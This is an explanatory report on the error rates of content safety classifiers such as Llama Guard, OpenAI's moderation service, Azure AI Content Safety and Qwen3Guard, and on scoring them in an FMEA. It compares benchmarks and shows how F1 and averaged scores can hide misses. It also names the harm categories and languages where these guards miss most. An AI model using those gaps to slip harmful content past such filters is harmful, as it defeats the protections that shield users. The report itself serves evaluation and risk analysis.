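# Miss and false-alarm rates of content safety classifiers, and the detection rating they support in an FMEA

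## What do the two error rates measure, and where does an FMEA use them?

A content safety classifier is a program that labels text, and in some versions images, as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers to catch requests for weapons instructions, encouragement of self-harm, hate speech and similar material. A classifier can err by passing harmful content or by flagging harmless content. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method from reliability engineering in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and rate each one, partly by how well the existing controls would detect it. An analyst who lists a classifier among those controls has to turn its error rates into a detection rating from 1 to 10.

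### What the classifier does and where it sits

The classifiers are either guard models, which developers release for others to run on their own machines, or moderation services, which run on the provider's servers and receive content through an API (an interface for requests from other programs). Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, is a language model with 12 billion parameters. According to a copy of Meta's model card, project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it writes out whether a prompt or response is safe and, if not, which categories of harm it falls under. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a moderation service that returns one overall flag, plus a yes-or-no answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* explains that another service, Azure AI Content Safety, covers four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and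 grades each at severity 0, 2, 4 or 6.

A downloaded guard model stays the same until its user replaces it, but the provider of a hosted service can change the model while customers are using it. OpenAI plans to upgrade its underlying model continuously, so an error rate measured last year may be for a model no longer in use. Outside testers also get less information from a hosted service. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guard models and services, left out measures that need a confidence value because Azure's service and some others do not provide one.

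Either form can serve as an input guard, which checks the user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot's language model, or as an output guard, which checks the reply before it reaches the user. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA (which develops its own guard models), explains that both are useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer, which only the output guard can catch. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prescribes separate instructions for the two jobs. For agents, which act through software tools, Microsoft's *guardrails overview* adds two more checkpoints, one on the action the agent proposes and one on what the tool returns.

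A flag blocks a reply only if the application acts on it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and the chatbot's model generates its reply whatever the scores are. If the application streams the reply word by word, the scores for it arrive only once the full text exists. If the developer shows the words as they arrive and checks the flag afterwards, the user will have read the reply before the application can block it, even when the classifier flags it correctly.

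### Four outcomes from 1,000 items

Measuring a classifier's errors requires a separate set of labels to treat as correct, usually from human reviewers. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 chatbot replies and judge 100 harmful and 900 harmless, so the prevalence of harmful replies is 10%. The classifier then labels the same replies. The numbers below are invented.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
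|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless reply | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Share of harmful items that it passes | 20 / 100 | 20% |
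| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of harmless items that it flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 71.1% |

Some publications give specificity, the share of harmless items that the classifier passes, which is one minus the false-alarm rate (here 95%).

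Most confusion about these figures comes from their denominators. Recall and the miss rate are shares of the harmful items, and the false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so it falls when harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier behaves exactly as before. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts, and one of its charts gives each cell as a share of all the prompts. In that chart, the misses of Alibaba's Qwen Guard are 8.8%, and the caption presents such shares as false negative rates. But only 54.7% of the prompts were harmful, and Qwen Guard missed 16% of those, as the paper's tables confirm. An analyst who copied the chart's figure would understate the miss rate by nearly half.

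The error rates also depend on what counts as a flag. Qwen Guard has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag, the model's recall was 84.0% and its precision 68.8%. When they counted it as a pass, with the same model and prompts, recall dropped to 46.8% and precision rose to 89.1%. Azure's customers face a similar decision when they choose the severity grade at which their application steps in. A recall figure is incomplete unless that choice is reported with it.

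### Why F1 cannot stand in for recall

Much of the published evidence consists of F1 scores. The public leaderboard of GuardBench, a benchmark for guard models, shows its results in F1, and *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 for every classifier it tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the safety of reasoning models' output, calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", though its evaluation also uses the two error rates. A sensible reason to use F1 is that it penalises false alarms, whereas recall alone gives a perfect score to a useless classifier that flags everything. F1 works reasonably well for ranking products whose buyers mind both errors about equally.

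It does a poor job of showing how much harm gets through. F1 has an equivalent form in terms of the cells:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

In the example that is 160 / 225. The formula adds the 20 misses to the 45 false alarms, and only the sum affects the result. Other classifiers can therefore reach exactly the same F1 on the same 1,000 replies with a very different mix of errors:

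| Classifier | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64.0% | 20% | 5.0% | 71.1% |
| B | 96 | 4 | 74 | 56.5% | 4% | 8.2% | 71.1% |
| C | 64 | 36 | 16 | 80.0% | 36% | 1.8% | 71.1% |

Classifier C lets through nine times as many harmful replies as classifier B. Accuracy, the share of all items with the correct label, is misleading here because it is higher for C (94.8%) than for B (92.2%).

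Real guard models show the same effect in milder form. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, two small models, Intel's PoliteGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, had F1 scores of 57.8% and 58.6%. PoliteGuard missed 41% of the harmful prompts and ShieldGemma missed 55%, but the four cells in the paper imply false-alarm rates of about 63% for PoliteGuard and 26% for ShieldGemma. Near the top of the same ranking, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety had a slightly higher F1 than Qwen Guard, 76.1% to 75.6%, but it missed 23% of the harmful prompts against Qwen Guard's 16%, so a buyer who went by F1 alone would pick the model that misses more. Artificial Analysis also uses average F1 as its headline figure, but it concedes that F1 "does not show where the errors come from" and charts recall and specificity separately.

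Where a source gives F1 and precision but not recall, the recall is recoverable. Write P for precision and R for recall. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and solving for R gives

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

For ShieldGemma, with an F1 of 58.6% and a precision of 82.2%, the formula gives a recall of 45.5%, the value the paper reports. Both inputs must come from the same test set. An average F1 over several test sets can't be converted this way, because applying the formula to averages generally gives a different result from applying it to each test set and averaging the recalls.

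A test set that holds only harmful items is simpler. There are no harmless items to flag by mistake, so precision is 1 whenever the classifier flags anything, and the formula shrinks to

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, is such a set. Choi and colleagues report an F1 of 67.2% on it for the first Llama Guard, which converts to a recall of 50.6%. Their F1 scores for OpenAI's moderation service and Azure's are 9.6% and 5.3%, which convert to recalls of 5.0% and 2.7%. Those two low recalls need careful interpretation, because a service will miss most of what it was not built to detect. Harsh and colleagues counted 297 HarmBench requests about copyright, cybercrime and other illegal activity, or misinformation, subjects that lie largely outside Azure's four categories. For a chatbot operator who needed that content caught, these are still misses.

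If a source reports only F1, and the test set mixes harmful and harmless items, the same formula still gives a minimum recall of F1 / (2 − F1). The F1 of 71.1% for the three classifiers above is therefore compatible with any recall from about 55% to 100%, which is a very wide range for a number that readers tend to take as a grade.

### One row of an FMEA worksheet

In an FMEA, analysts examine a system function by function. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a generic procedure in which they record each failure mode (a specific way a function can fail) and its causes and effects, then score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Each score commonly runs from 1 to 10, and the product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN). The analysts then propose actions, usually starting with the highest RPNs. The row below is an invented example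 for a public chatbot, scored on the scales in Mississippi State University's *Suggested Evaluation Criteria for Severity (S)*.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The chatbot's reply contains instructions for self-harm |
| Effect | A user in crisis follows the instructions and suffers an injury |
| Cause | The model's safety training did not cover requests phrased as fiction |
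| Current controls | An output guard reads every reply, and the application withholds flagged replies |
| Severity (S) | 9: the failure affects safety |
| Occurrence (O) | 4: about 1 reply in 2,000, before any classifier acts |
| Detection (D) | 2: the analyst claims a very high likelihood of detection |
| RPN | 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 |

A lower detection score (D) means better detection. A score of 1 means the control is almost certain to detect the failure, and 10 means there is no known control. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses the more accurate name "lack of detectability". Without the output guard or a replacement, D would be 10 and the RPN would be 360. The analyst claims a detection credit for the classifier by lowering D from 10 to 2, which reduces the RPN by four fifths.

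The miss rate bears on this score because D depends on how likely the output guard is to flag the harmful reply if the chatbot produces it. The natural evidence is recall on harmful replies of this kind. Recall on prompts is evidence of whether an input guard would notice the request that causes the failure. FMEA practice allows a control to detect either the cause or the failure mode, but the two need separate measurements. Harsh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis both tested only prompts, so their recall figures are weak evidence about the guard in this row.

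The false-alarm rate belongs in a separate row of the worksheet because it does not affect the self-harm row. The failure mode in this separate row is that the chatbot withholds a harmless answer, for example from someone asking how to support a suicidal friend. The classifier is the cause of that failure, and its false-alarm rate informs the occurrence score. Classifier A flags 1 in 20 harmless replies, a frequency to which Mississippi State University assigns an occurrence score of 7. F1 is unsuitable for either row because it combines evidence for the detection score in one with evidence for the occurrence score in the other.

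The RPN has a similar weakness, because different scores can give the same product. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) warns that a team can ignore a high-risk failure mode as a result. The row above, with a severity of 9 and a detection score of 2, has an RPN of 72, and so does a slight annoyance with a severity of 2, the same occurrence score and a detection score of 9. The more severe failure ranks no higher only because the analyst trusted the classifier enough to give it a detection score of 2.

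That trust often rests on judgement, since FMEA scores are frequently subjective. Analysts could score content safety classifiers more objectively, because researchers have measured their miss rates and some detection scales attach percentages to the scores. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016) gives a detection probability of 76–85% a score of 2 and one of 56–65% a score of 4, and it requires no corrective action for an RPN of 100 or less. If an analyst applied both rules to the chatbot, classifier A, with a recall of 80%, would give an RPN of 72 and need no corrective action, while classifier C, with a recall of 64% and the same F1, would give an RPN of 144 and need it.

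It is unclear whether this borrowing is legitimate. A chatbot is not a radiography device, and it seems odd to call an output guard very likely to detect the failure when it passes one harmful reply in five. A classifier also has no single recall that an analyst can look up. Microsoft states that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for its own service, since performance depends on the customer's use and data. Two questions therefore remain, which are what detection rating a known recall supports and what it would take to know a classifier's recall for a particular use.

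## What error rates do the developers report for their own classifiers?

Meta publishes both recall and false-alarm rates for its recent guard models. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team mostly publish F1 scores or similar summaries, and Microsoft declines to give a general accuracy figure. Meta's figures also need careful reading, because recall for the same model can differ widely between tests. Meta measured 93% recall for Llama Guard 3 on one internal test, but its figures from a later internal test imply about 65%.

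### Meta: four versions of Llama Guard

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced the first version in *Llama Guard*. To build its training and test sets, they took the opening prompts from conversations released by Anthropic and had an internal Llama model write replies. Meta's in-house red team (staff who normally probe models for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies under Meta's own taxonomy of six harms. A random quarter of the pairs became the test set and the rest went into training.

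Llama Guard gives each prompt or reply a probability of being unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 86.4% of harmful prompts and 86.7% of harmful replies. Inan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but their precision figures (88.0% for prompts and 90.0% for replies) and the share of harmful items in the data imply a rate of about 11% for both.

The overall recall mostly reflects criminal planning, which accounts for 58% of the harmful replies. When Meta tested the harms one at a time, recall on replies was 88% for criminal planning and between 75% and 78% for violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, and self-harm. The self-harm recall, 75%, is the relevant figure for the self-harm row in the FMEA example. But the whole dataset contains only 96 self-harm replies, so the test set had about 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 88%.

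*Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for the third version, reports much better results. On an internal English test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 94.3% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, and 93.1% of harmful replies with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. It caught 80.5% of harmful replies in other languages and 88.4% of those involving search or code tools, but it also flagged 17.6% of harmless replies involving these tools. Meta says users can set a threshold on the model's probability of "unsafe", but doesn't state which threshold produced these results or who labelled the test set.

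In the model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for English text. All the results are for replies from an in-house test set, and Meta again doesn't state the threshold or say who labelled the replies. The last two columns below are the new results minus the changes Meta states, assuming those changes are in percentage points.

| Content judged | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Llama Guard 3 recall | Llama Guard 3 false-alarm rate |
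|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 31% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 14% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 57% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Prompt with one image | 41% | 59% | 9% | 38% | 31% | 9% |
| Prompt with several images | 61% | 39% | 9% | 52% | 41% | 10% |

The largest gain, 20 points of recall on several images, is partly an artefact of the test, because the older vision model accepts only one image and Meta showed it only the last. On text in languages other than English, Llama Guard 4 misses more than half of the harmful replies but raises few false alarms. A lower threshold might therefore catch some of the replies it misses, but Meta doesn't publish results for other thresholds. Meta says in its developer documentation that it optimised the model for English and leaves the testing of other languages to developers.

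The English row is hard to reconcile with the earlier card, because the miss rate for the same model, Llama Guard 3, rose from 7% to 35%. The two versions before it had shown a similar change. *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, an outside summary of Meta's results, gives F1 scores for the first two versions on the test set that came with Llama Guard 2, which allows a comparison across all the releases.

| Model | F1 on the test set published with it | F1 on the test set published with its successor |
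|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 88.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 93.9% | about 53% |

Each version of Llama Guard scored better on its own test set than on the next version's. This is partly because Meta's taxonomy grew from 6 harms to 11 and then to 14, so the older models were tested on content they weren't trained to flag. The added categories can't explain the biggest drop, which was Llama Guard 3's on the Llama Guard 4 test set, because both versions have the same 14 categories.

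The averaging explains some of the difference. For the English row, Meta weighted 13 categories equally, and it warns that three of them (defamation, intellectual property and elections) may require up-to-date facts to judge. If Llama Guard 3 caught nothing in those three categories and 93% in each of the others, its average recall would still be 72%. The reported figure is lower, so the model must have done worse than 93% in other categories as well, probably because the new test items were harder, but the Llama Guard 4 card contains no explanation.

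### OpenAI: scores without a threshold, and a very strict one

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early model behind OpenAI's moderation service. Annotators labelled the data under OpenAI's own taxonomy, and auditors checked samples of their work. The team tested the model on customer traffic but couldn't share that test set for privacy and legal reasons, so it published results on a set of public text instead.

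Those results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the classifier's threshold varies. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's model scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.81 for self-harm and 0.61 for graphic violence. A high AUPRC means that some thresholds give both good precision and good recall, but the miss rate can still be high at the threshold a customer uses. When Inan and colleagues ran OpenAI's service on the replies in Meta's test set in 2023, its AUPRC was 0.77, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 33% of the harmful replies.

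Markov and colleagues also found that public text is a poor substitute for a service's own traffic. A model they trained only on public data had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on a sample of OpenAI's traffic. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled items from that traffic to the training data raised the score to 0.621. These were experimental models, not the released one, but a gap this large is a reason to be wary of any recall figure that comes only from public test sets.

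OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 model with omni-moderation. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), an outside evaluation, describes the new model as accepting images as well as text and covering more categories. OpenAI's developer guide explains the categories and scores but gives no recall or false-alarm rate. The 2022 results were measured on the old model, so they don't describe today's service.

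OpenAI's newest published measurements are for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that read a policy written by the user and label content under it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. The scoring is unusually strict, because OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct label for every policy.

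This measure counts an item as correct only if the model labels every policy correctly, so it mixes misses with false alarms. Suppose the policies cover hate, violence and self-harm, and the text is a threat against a religious group. The correct labels are yes, yes and no. A model that misses the violence gets no credit for the item, and neither does one that catches the hate and violence but wrongly flags self-harm. The measure also gets stricter as the number of policies grows. If errors on different policies were independent, an accuracy of 46.3% would require about 86% of the individual labels to be right with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so nobody can convert the result into a miss rate.

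The strict score can still be used to rank models on the same test. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, which is not available for download, scored 52.2%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the larger gpt-oss model, from which OpenAI built the larger safeguard model, scored 32.5%. OpenAI also tested the safeguard models on two public datasets. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on the moderation set from its 2022 paper. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, the larger model had an F1 of 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models.

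Elsewhere in the same report, the larger safeguard model has a score of 1.000 for self-harm, which an analyst could mistake for a detection rate. The score is the share of the model's own replies that were not unsafe when OpenAI used it as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against. It does not measure how well the model detects self-harm in other people's text.

### Microsoft: severity levels but no recall

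Customers of Azure AI Content Safety can choose to act on content at severity 2, 4 or 6 for each of its four harms, and each choice has its own recall and false-alarm rate. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* reports none of these rates, on the grounds that accuracy depends on the customer. That reason is sensible, and Meta's varying results lend it some support, but the analyst still has no figure to use.

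In 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta reported that Azure's service caught 51.5% of the harmful prompts and 56.4% of the harmful replies in Meta's test set. They tried cut-offs from 1 to 6 and used the one with the best average precision, but didn't say which it was. Choosing the cut-off on the test data gave Azure some advantage.

The taxonomy put Azure at a disadvantage, though. Azure's recall on replies was 83% for self-harm and 81% for sexual content, which are both among its four harm categories. It was 25% for criminal planning and 6% for illegal drugs and other controlled substances, which are outside those categories. Recall was only 37% for violence and hate, which Azure does cover, so matching category names don't guarantee that the classifier flags the same content. Weighted by the number of replies in each category, the category figures average about 31%, well below the overall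 recall of 56%, so Meta must have used different cut-offs or scoring rules for the categories and for the overall result.

### Qwen, NVIDIA and Google: F1 under favourable conditions

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers three sizes of Alibaba's guard model. Most of its test sets are public and use their creators' labels. The harm detection tables report only F1, though one chart plots precision and recall for four test sets. Items that the model labels controversial count as flagged in "strict" mode and as passed in "loose" mode.

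The headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test set. For the largest model on English prompts, that average is 90.0%, ahead of every rival. But a customer has to pick one mode without knowing in advance which will suit the content. Averaging the same table with a single mode gives 86.2% for strict and 86.3% for loose, both below the 87.0% of a rival guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark). On English replies, the model leads in either mode, averaging 83.6% for strict and 82.4% for loose, compared with 79.9% for the best rival, WildGuard.

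Whether strict or loose mode scores higher also depends on how the test set was labeled. On Aegis, which has strict labels, the largest model's F1 is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, its F1 is 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The Qwen team attributes this reversal to conflicting safety policies among the datasets.

One of the Chinese test sets is Qwen's own and covers politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen's taxonomy. The largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 88.6% on the set's 1,412 prompts, while the best rival gets 48.3% and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 gets 5.7%. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 76%. The rivals' low scores mostly reflect that their developers never set out to flag such content, yet the set counts for a third of the Chinese prompt average.

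NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 does much better on Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the researchers who introduced the model, than on SafeRLHF, another public dataset. In the Qwen team's tests, it beats every other classifier on Aegis 2.0, with an F1 of 86.8% on prompts and 87.6% on replies. Its F1 on SafeRLHF replies is 57.6%. These are a competitor's measurements, but the Qwen team had little reason to put NVIDIA first on Aegis 2.0.

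Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) tests three sizes of guard model on 4,500 items, half of them prompts and half replies. Language models wrote most of the text, three human raters judged each item under Google's policies, and the majority decided the label. Google preferred items that were hard for an earlier model to classify, so the set is probably more difficult than a random sample. F1 ranged from 82.5% to 83.0% on prompts and from 74.3% to 75.8% on replies.

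But Google reports "optimal" F1, which is the score at whichever threshold gives the best result. Customers could find that threshold only with labelled data of their own. For prompts, Google's scores imply a recall of at least 70%, by the formula F1 / (2 − F1), whereas Harsh and colleagues measured 45.5% for ShieldGemma on their collection of prompts. The gap could come from the threshold, the content or the labels. An analyst can't tell which from F1 alone. (*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is about moderating images, so it does not update these text results.)

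### Private tests, in-house taxonomies and missing recalls

Self-reported figures are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test. Meta's claim that Llama Guard 4 catches slightly more harmful English text than Llama Guard 3, with fewer false alarms, is believable even though the test set is private, because both models were scored on the same items and labels. That would be enough to justify an upgrade, but a chatbot operator couldn't use it to estimate how many harmful replies will get through, because that depends on whether the operator's chatbot produces replies like those in Meta's test set, which nobody outside Meta can inspect.

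A developer's own figure can be far lower than another team's, so treating it as a best case and marking it down a little isn't reliable. The Qwen team measured an F1 of 97.2% for Llama Guard 4 on HarmBench's prompts. Because HarmBench contains only harmful requests, that F1 converts to a recall of about 95%, far above the 69% Meta reports. Meta tested replies across 13 categories, which seems to be much harder than spotting blunt requests.

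Disagreement over what counts as harmful is a deeper problem than secrecy, because publishing a test set would not resolve it. The annotator instructions in *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models, list profanity as an unsafe category and give the example of someone swearing about a person who had "better not show up again". Meta's taxonomy for Llama Guard 4 has no category for swearing, so the model could be correct under Meta's rules to pass that sentence, even though IBM's rules would make it a miss. Meta says it left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card because of this kind of mismatch.

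Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each outperformed the other on its own developer's data. On Meta's prompts in 2023, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. Each result measures how well a classifier applies one company's definition of harm, so a chatbot operator with another definition needs a different measurement.

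When developers publish only F1, the miss rate could fall anywhere in a wide range, even if one accepts the test set and the labels. The table applies the same formula for the lowest possible recall to some of the scores above. The Qwen3Guard row adds a public set of replies.

| Classifier | Test set | F1 | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 82.9% | 71% | 29% |
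| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | ToxicChat prompts | 79.3% | 66% | 34% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google's replies | 75.3% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | WildGuardTest replies | 78.9% | 65% | 35% |

The true miss rate in each row could be anywhere from zero to the value in the last column. On the radiography scale from the FMEA example, the ShieldGemma range alone is consistent with a detection score of either 2 or 4.

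A published recall can be a poor guide to a single failure mode, such as the one in the self-harm row. Meta's 69% for Llama Guard 4 is an average over 13 equally weighted categories. The model could miss every self-harm reply in the test set and still reach 69% if it caught an average of 75% in the other 12 categories.

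## How much do guard models miss in independent tests?

In independent tests, current guard models miss between 5% and 75% of harmful prompts. Assessing an output guard requires miss rates on harmful replies, but fewer testers report these. One recent comparison found rates from 14% to 48%. The ranges reflect differences between tests as much as differences between models. Llama Guard 4, for example, missed 36% of the harmful prompts in one test and 67% in another.

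### Fourteen models on 79,331 prompts

Harsh and colleagues reported the highest miss rates at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They ran 14 open models on English prompts from four public datasets. HarmBench and StrongREJECT supplied 257 requests that a chatbot should refuse. BeaverTails, a set of question-and-answer pairs labelled by human annotators, supplied another 11,553 harmful items. The other 67,521 items, including all 35,938 harmless ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of natural text. The team kept eight categories of harm, such as violence, threats and profanity, and removed subjects such as cybercrime, financial crime and political content.

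Recall and precision together give the false-alarm rate. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% of the 43,393 harmful prompts, or about 14,460. Its precision was 78.5%, so it must also have flagged about 3,960 harmless prompts, or 11% of them. The last column below shows the false-alarm rate calculated this way for every model.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
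| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 16.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 22.7% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 26.2% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 29.1% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 31.2% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 33.4% | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 36.4% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60.3% | 39.7% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 58.7% | 41.3% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 48.9% | 22% |
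| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 54.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 75.1% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 15.8% | 84.2% | 10% |

The paper's chart of the four outcomes disagrees with the table for most models. The chart implies false-alarm rates of 46% for Qwen Guard, 27% for Llama Guard 4 and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The Qwen Guard rate matches the table, but the other two are more than twice the table's rates. The table is probably right, because the paper's precision, accuracy and ROC-AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the two classes) each lead to 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The same measures give 54% for PoliteGuard and 12% for ShieldGemma, compared with 63% and 26% in the chart. The chart also implies a precision of 60% for Llama Guard 4, but the paper's own results give 78.5%.

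Every model with a recall above 70% flagged at least 31% of the harmless prompts. Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because missed harm is worse than a false alarm, but a model can rank higher this way just by flagging more prompts. A classifier that flagged prompts at random would have equal recall and false-alarm rates, so recall minus the false-alarm rate is a better sign of skill. That difference is 46 points for Nemotron, 38 for Qwen Guard (the seventh largest) and only 5 for PoliteGuard, which was built to judge politeness.

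Recall also varies with the kind of harm. Averaged over the 14 models, it is 78% for suicide and self-harm, 71% for violence, 62% for hate speech, 59% for sexual content, 57% for health misinformation, 54% for harassment, 51% for profanity and 43% for threats. Three small classifiers, PoliteGuard, MetaHateBERT and EthicalEye, lower some of these averages because they are not general-purpose guards. Without them, the range is wider, from 90% for suicide and self-harm to 46% for threats.

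For an input guard against the self-harm failure in the FMEA example, the relevant recalls are 97.7% for Qwen Guard, 81.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 61.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard. These were measured on 173 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 4 is roughly 75% to 87%.

Miss rates differ between categories partly because the prompts come from different datasets. All the self-harm prompts come from BeaverTails, while most of the threats and profanity come from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the harmful items from BeaverTails but only 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts. It missed 19% of violence and self-harm but 83% of harassment, profanity and threats, which Harsh and colleagues suggest is because it relies on keywords. But profanity is the easiest harm to find by keyword, and the model missed 88% of it. A more likely reason is that Meta's taxonomy has no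 category for swearing.

### Most of the labels come from another classifier

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items and all the harmless ones. Their labels come from Perspective API, an automated service that scores the toxicity of text between 0 and 1, rather than from human reviewers. For most of the benchmark, "recall" therefore means agreement with Perspective.

Each item in RealToxicityPrompts has an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the two parts on each of seven kinds of toxicity, and called the item harmful if the highest average exceeded 0.5. But they tested the guards on the prompts only. If a prompt scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55, so the item counts as harmful and a guard that passes the prompt gets a miss. If a prompt scores 0.8 and its continuation 0.1, the average is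 0.45, and a guard that flags the prompt gets a false alarm. BeaverTails has a similar problem, since its annotators judged the question together with the answer.

The counts in the paper also imply that 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts items have a Perspective score between 0.4 and 0.6, close enough to the cut-off that a small change in the score would reverse the label. Harsh and colleagues tested the effect of this by moving the cut-off while keeping the guard models' answers the same.

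| Label cut-off | Harmful share of benchmark | Qwen Guard recall | Nemotron recall | WildGuard recall | Llama Guard 4 recall | gpt-oss-safeguard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 75.7% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 77.3% | 73.8% | 33.3% | 24.9% |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 43.6% | 30.2% |
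| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% | 33.4% |

Qwen Guard's miss rate on the same answers varies from 8% to 29% across the cut-offs in the table. The paper justifies its cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in its results F1 peaks at 0.4 for all five leading models. The ranking depends less on the cut-off than the miss rates do, since Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off.

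Recall rises with the cut-off partly because the mix of harmful items changes. Fewer RealToxicityPrompts items count as harmful, while the 11,810 harmful items from the other datasets, which are easier to detect, stay. These easier items make up 61% of the harmful total at a cut-off of 0.7, compared with 27% at 0.5. Without them, Llama Guard 4's recall is about 29% on text that Perspective scores above 0.7 for toxicity, so borderline labels can't explain most of its misses.

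The false-alarm rates depend more on the borderline items. At a cut-off of 0.3, only 7,479 items count as harmless, and the published figures imply that Nemotron's false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 9% and Qwen Guard's from 46% to 25%. Many of the false alarms were therefore on text that Perspective had scored as fairly toxic.

The results depend even more on how Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial", is counted. Counting it as a pass lowers the guard's recall to 46.8% and moves it from first place to tenth, but also cuts its false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%. With that setting, Qwen Guard still catches more than Llama Guard 4 on this benchmark and raises fewer false alarms.

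The two sets of results imply that the model labelled about 30,200 prompts controversial. The benchmark classes 53% of these as harmful, compared with about 26% of the prompts the model labelled safe, so the controversial label is somewhat informative. An operator who blocks every controversial prompt would catch about 16,000 more harmful prompts but would also block about 14,000 harmless ones.

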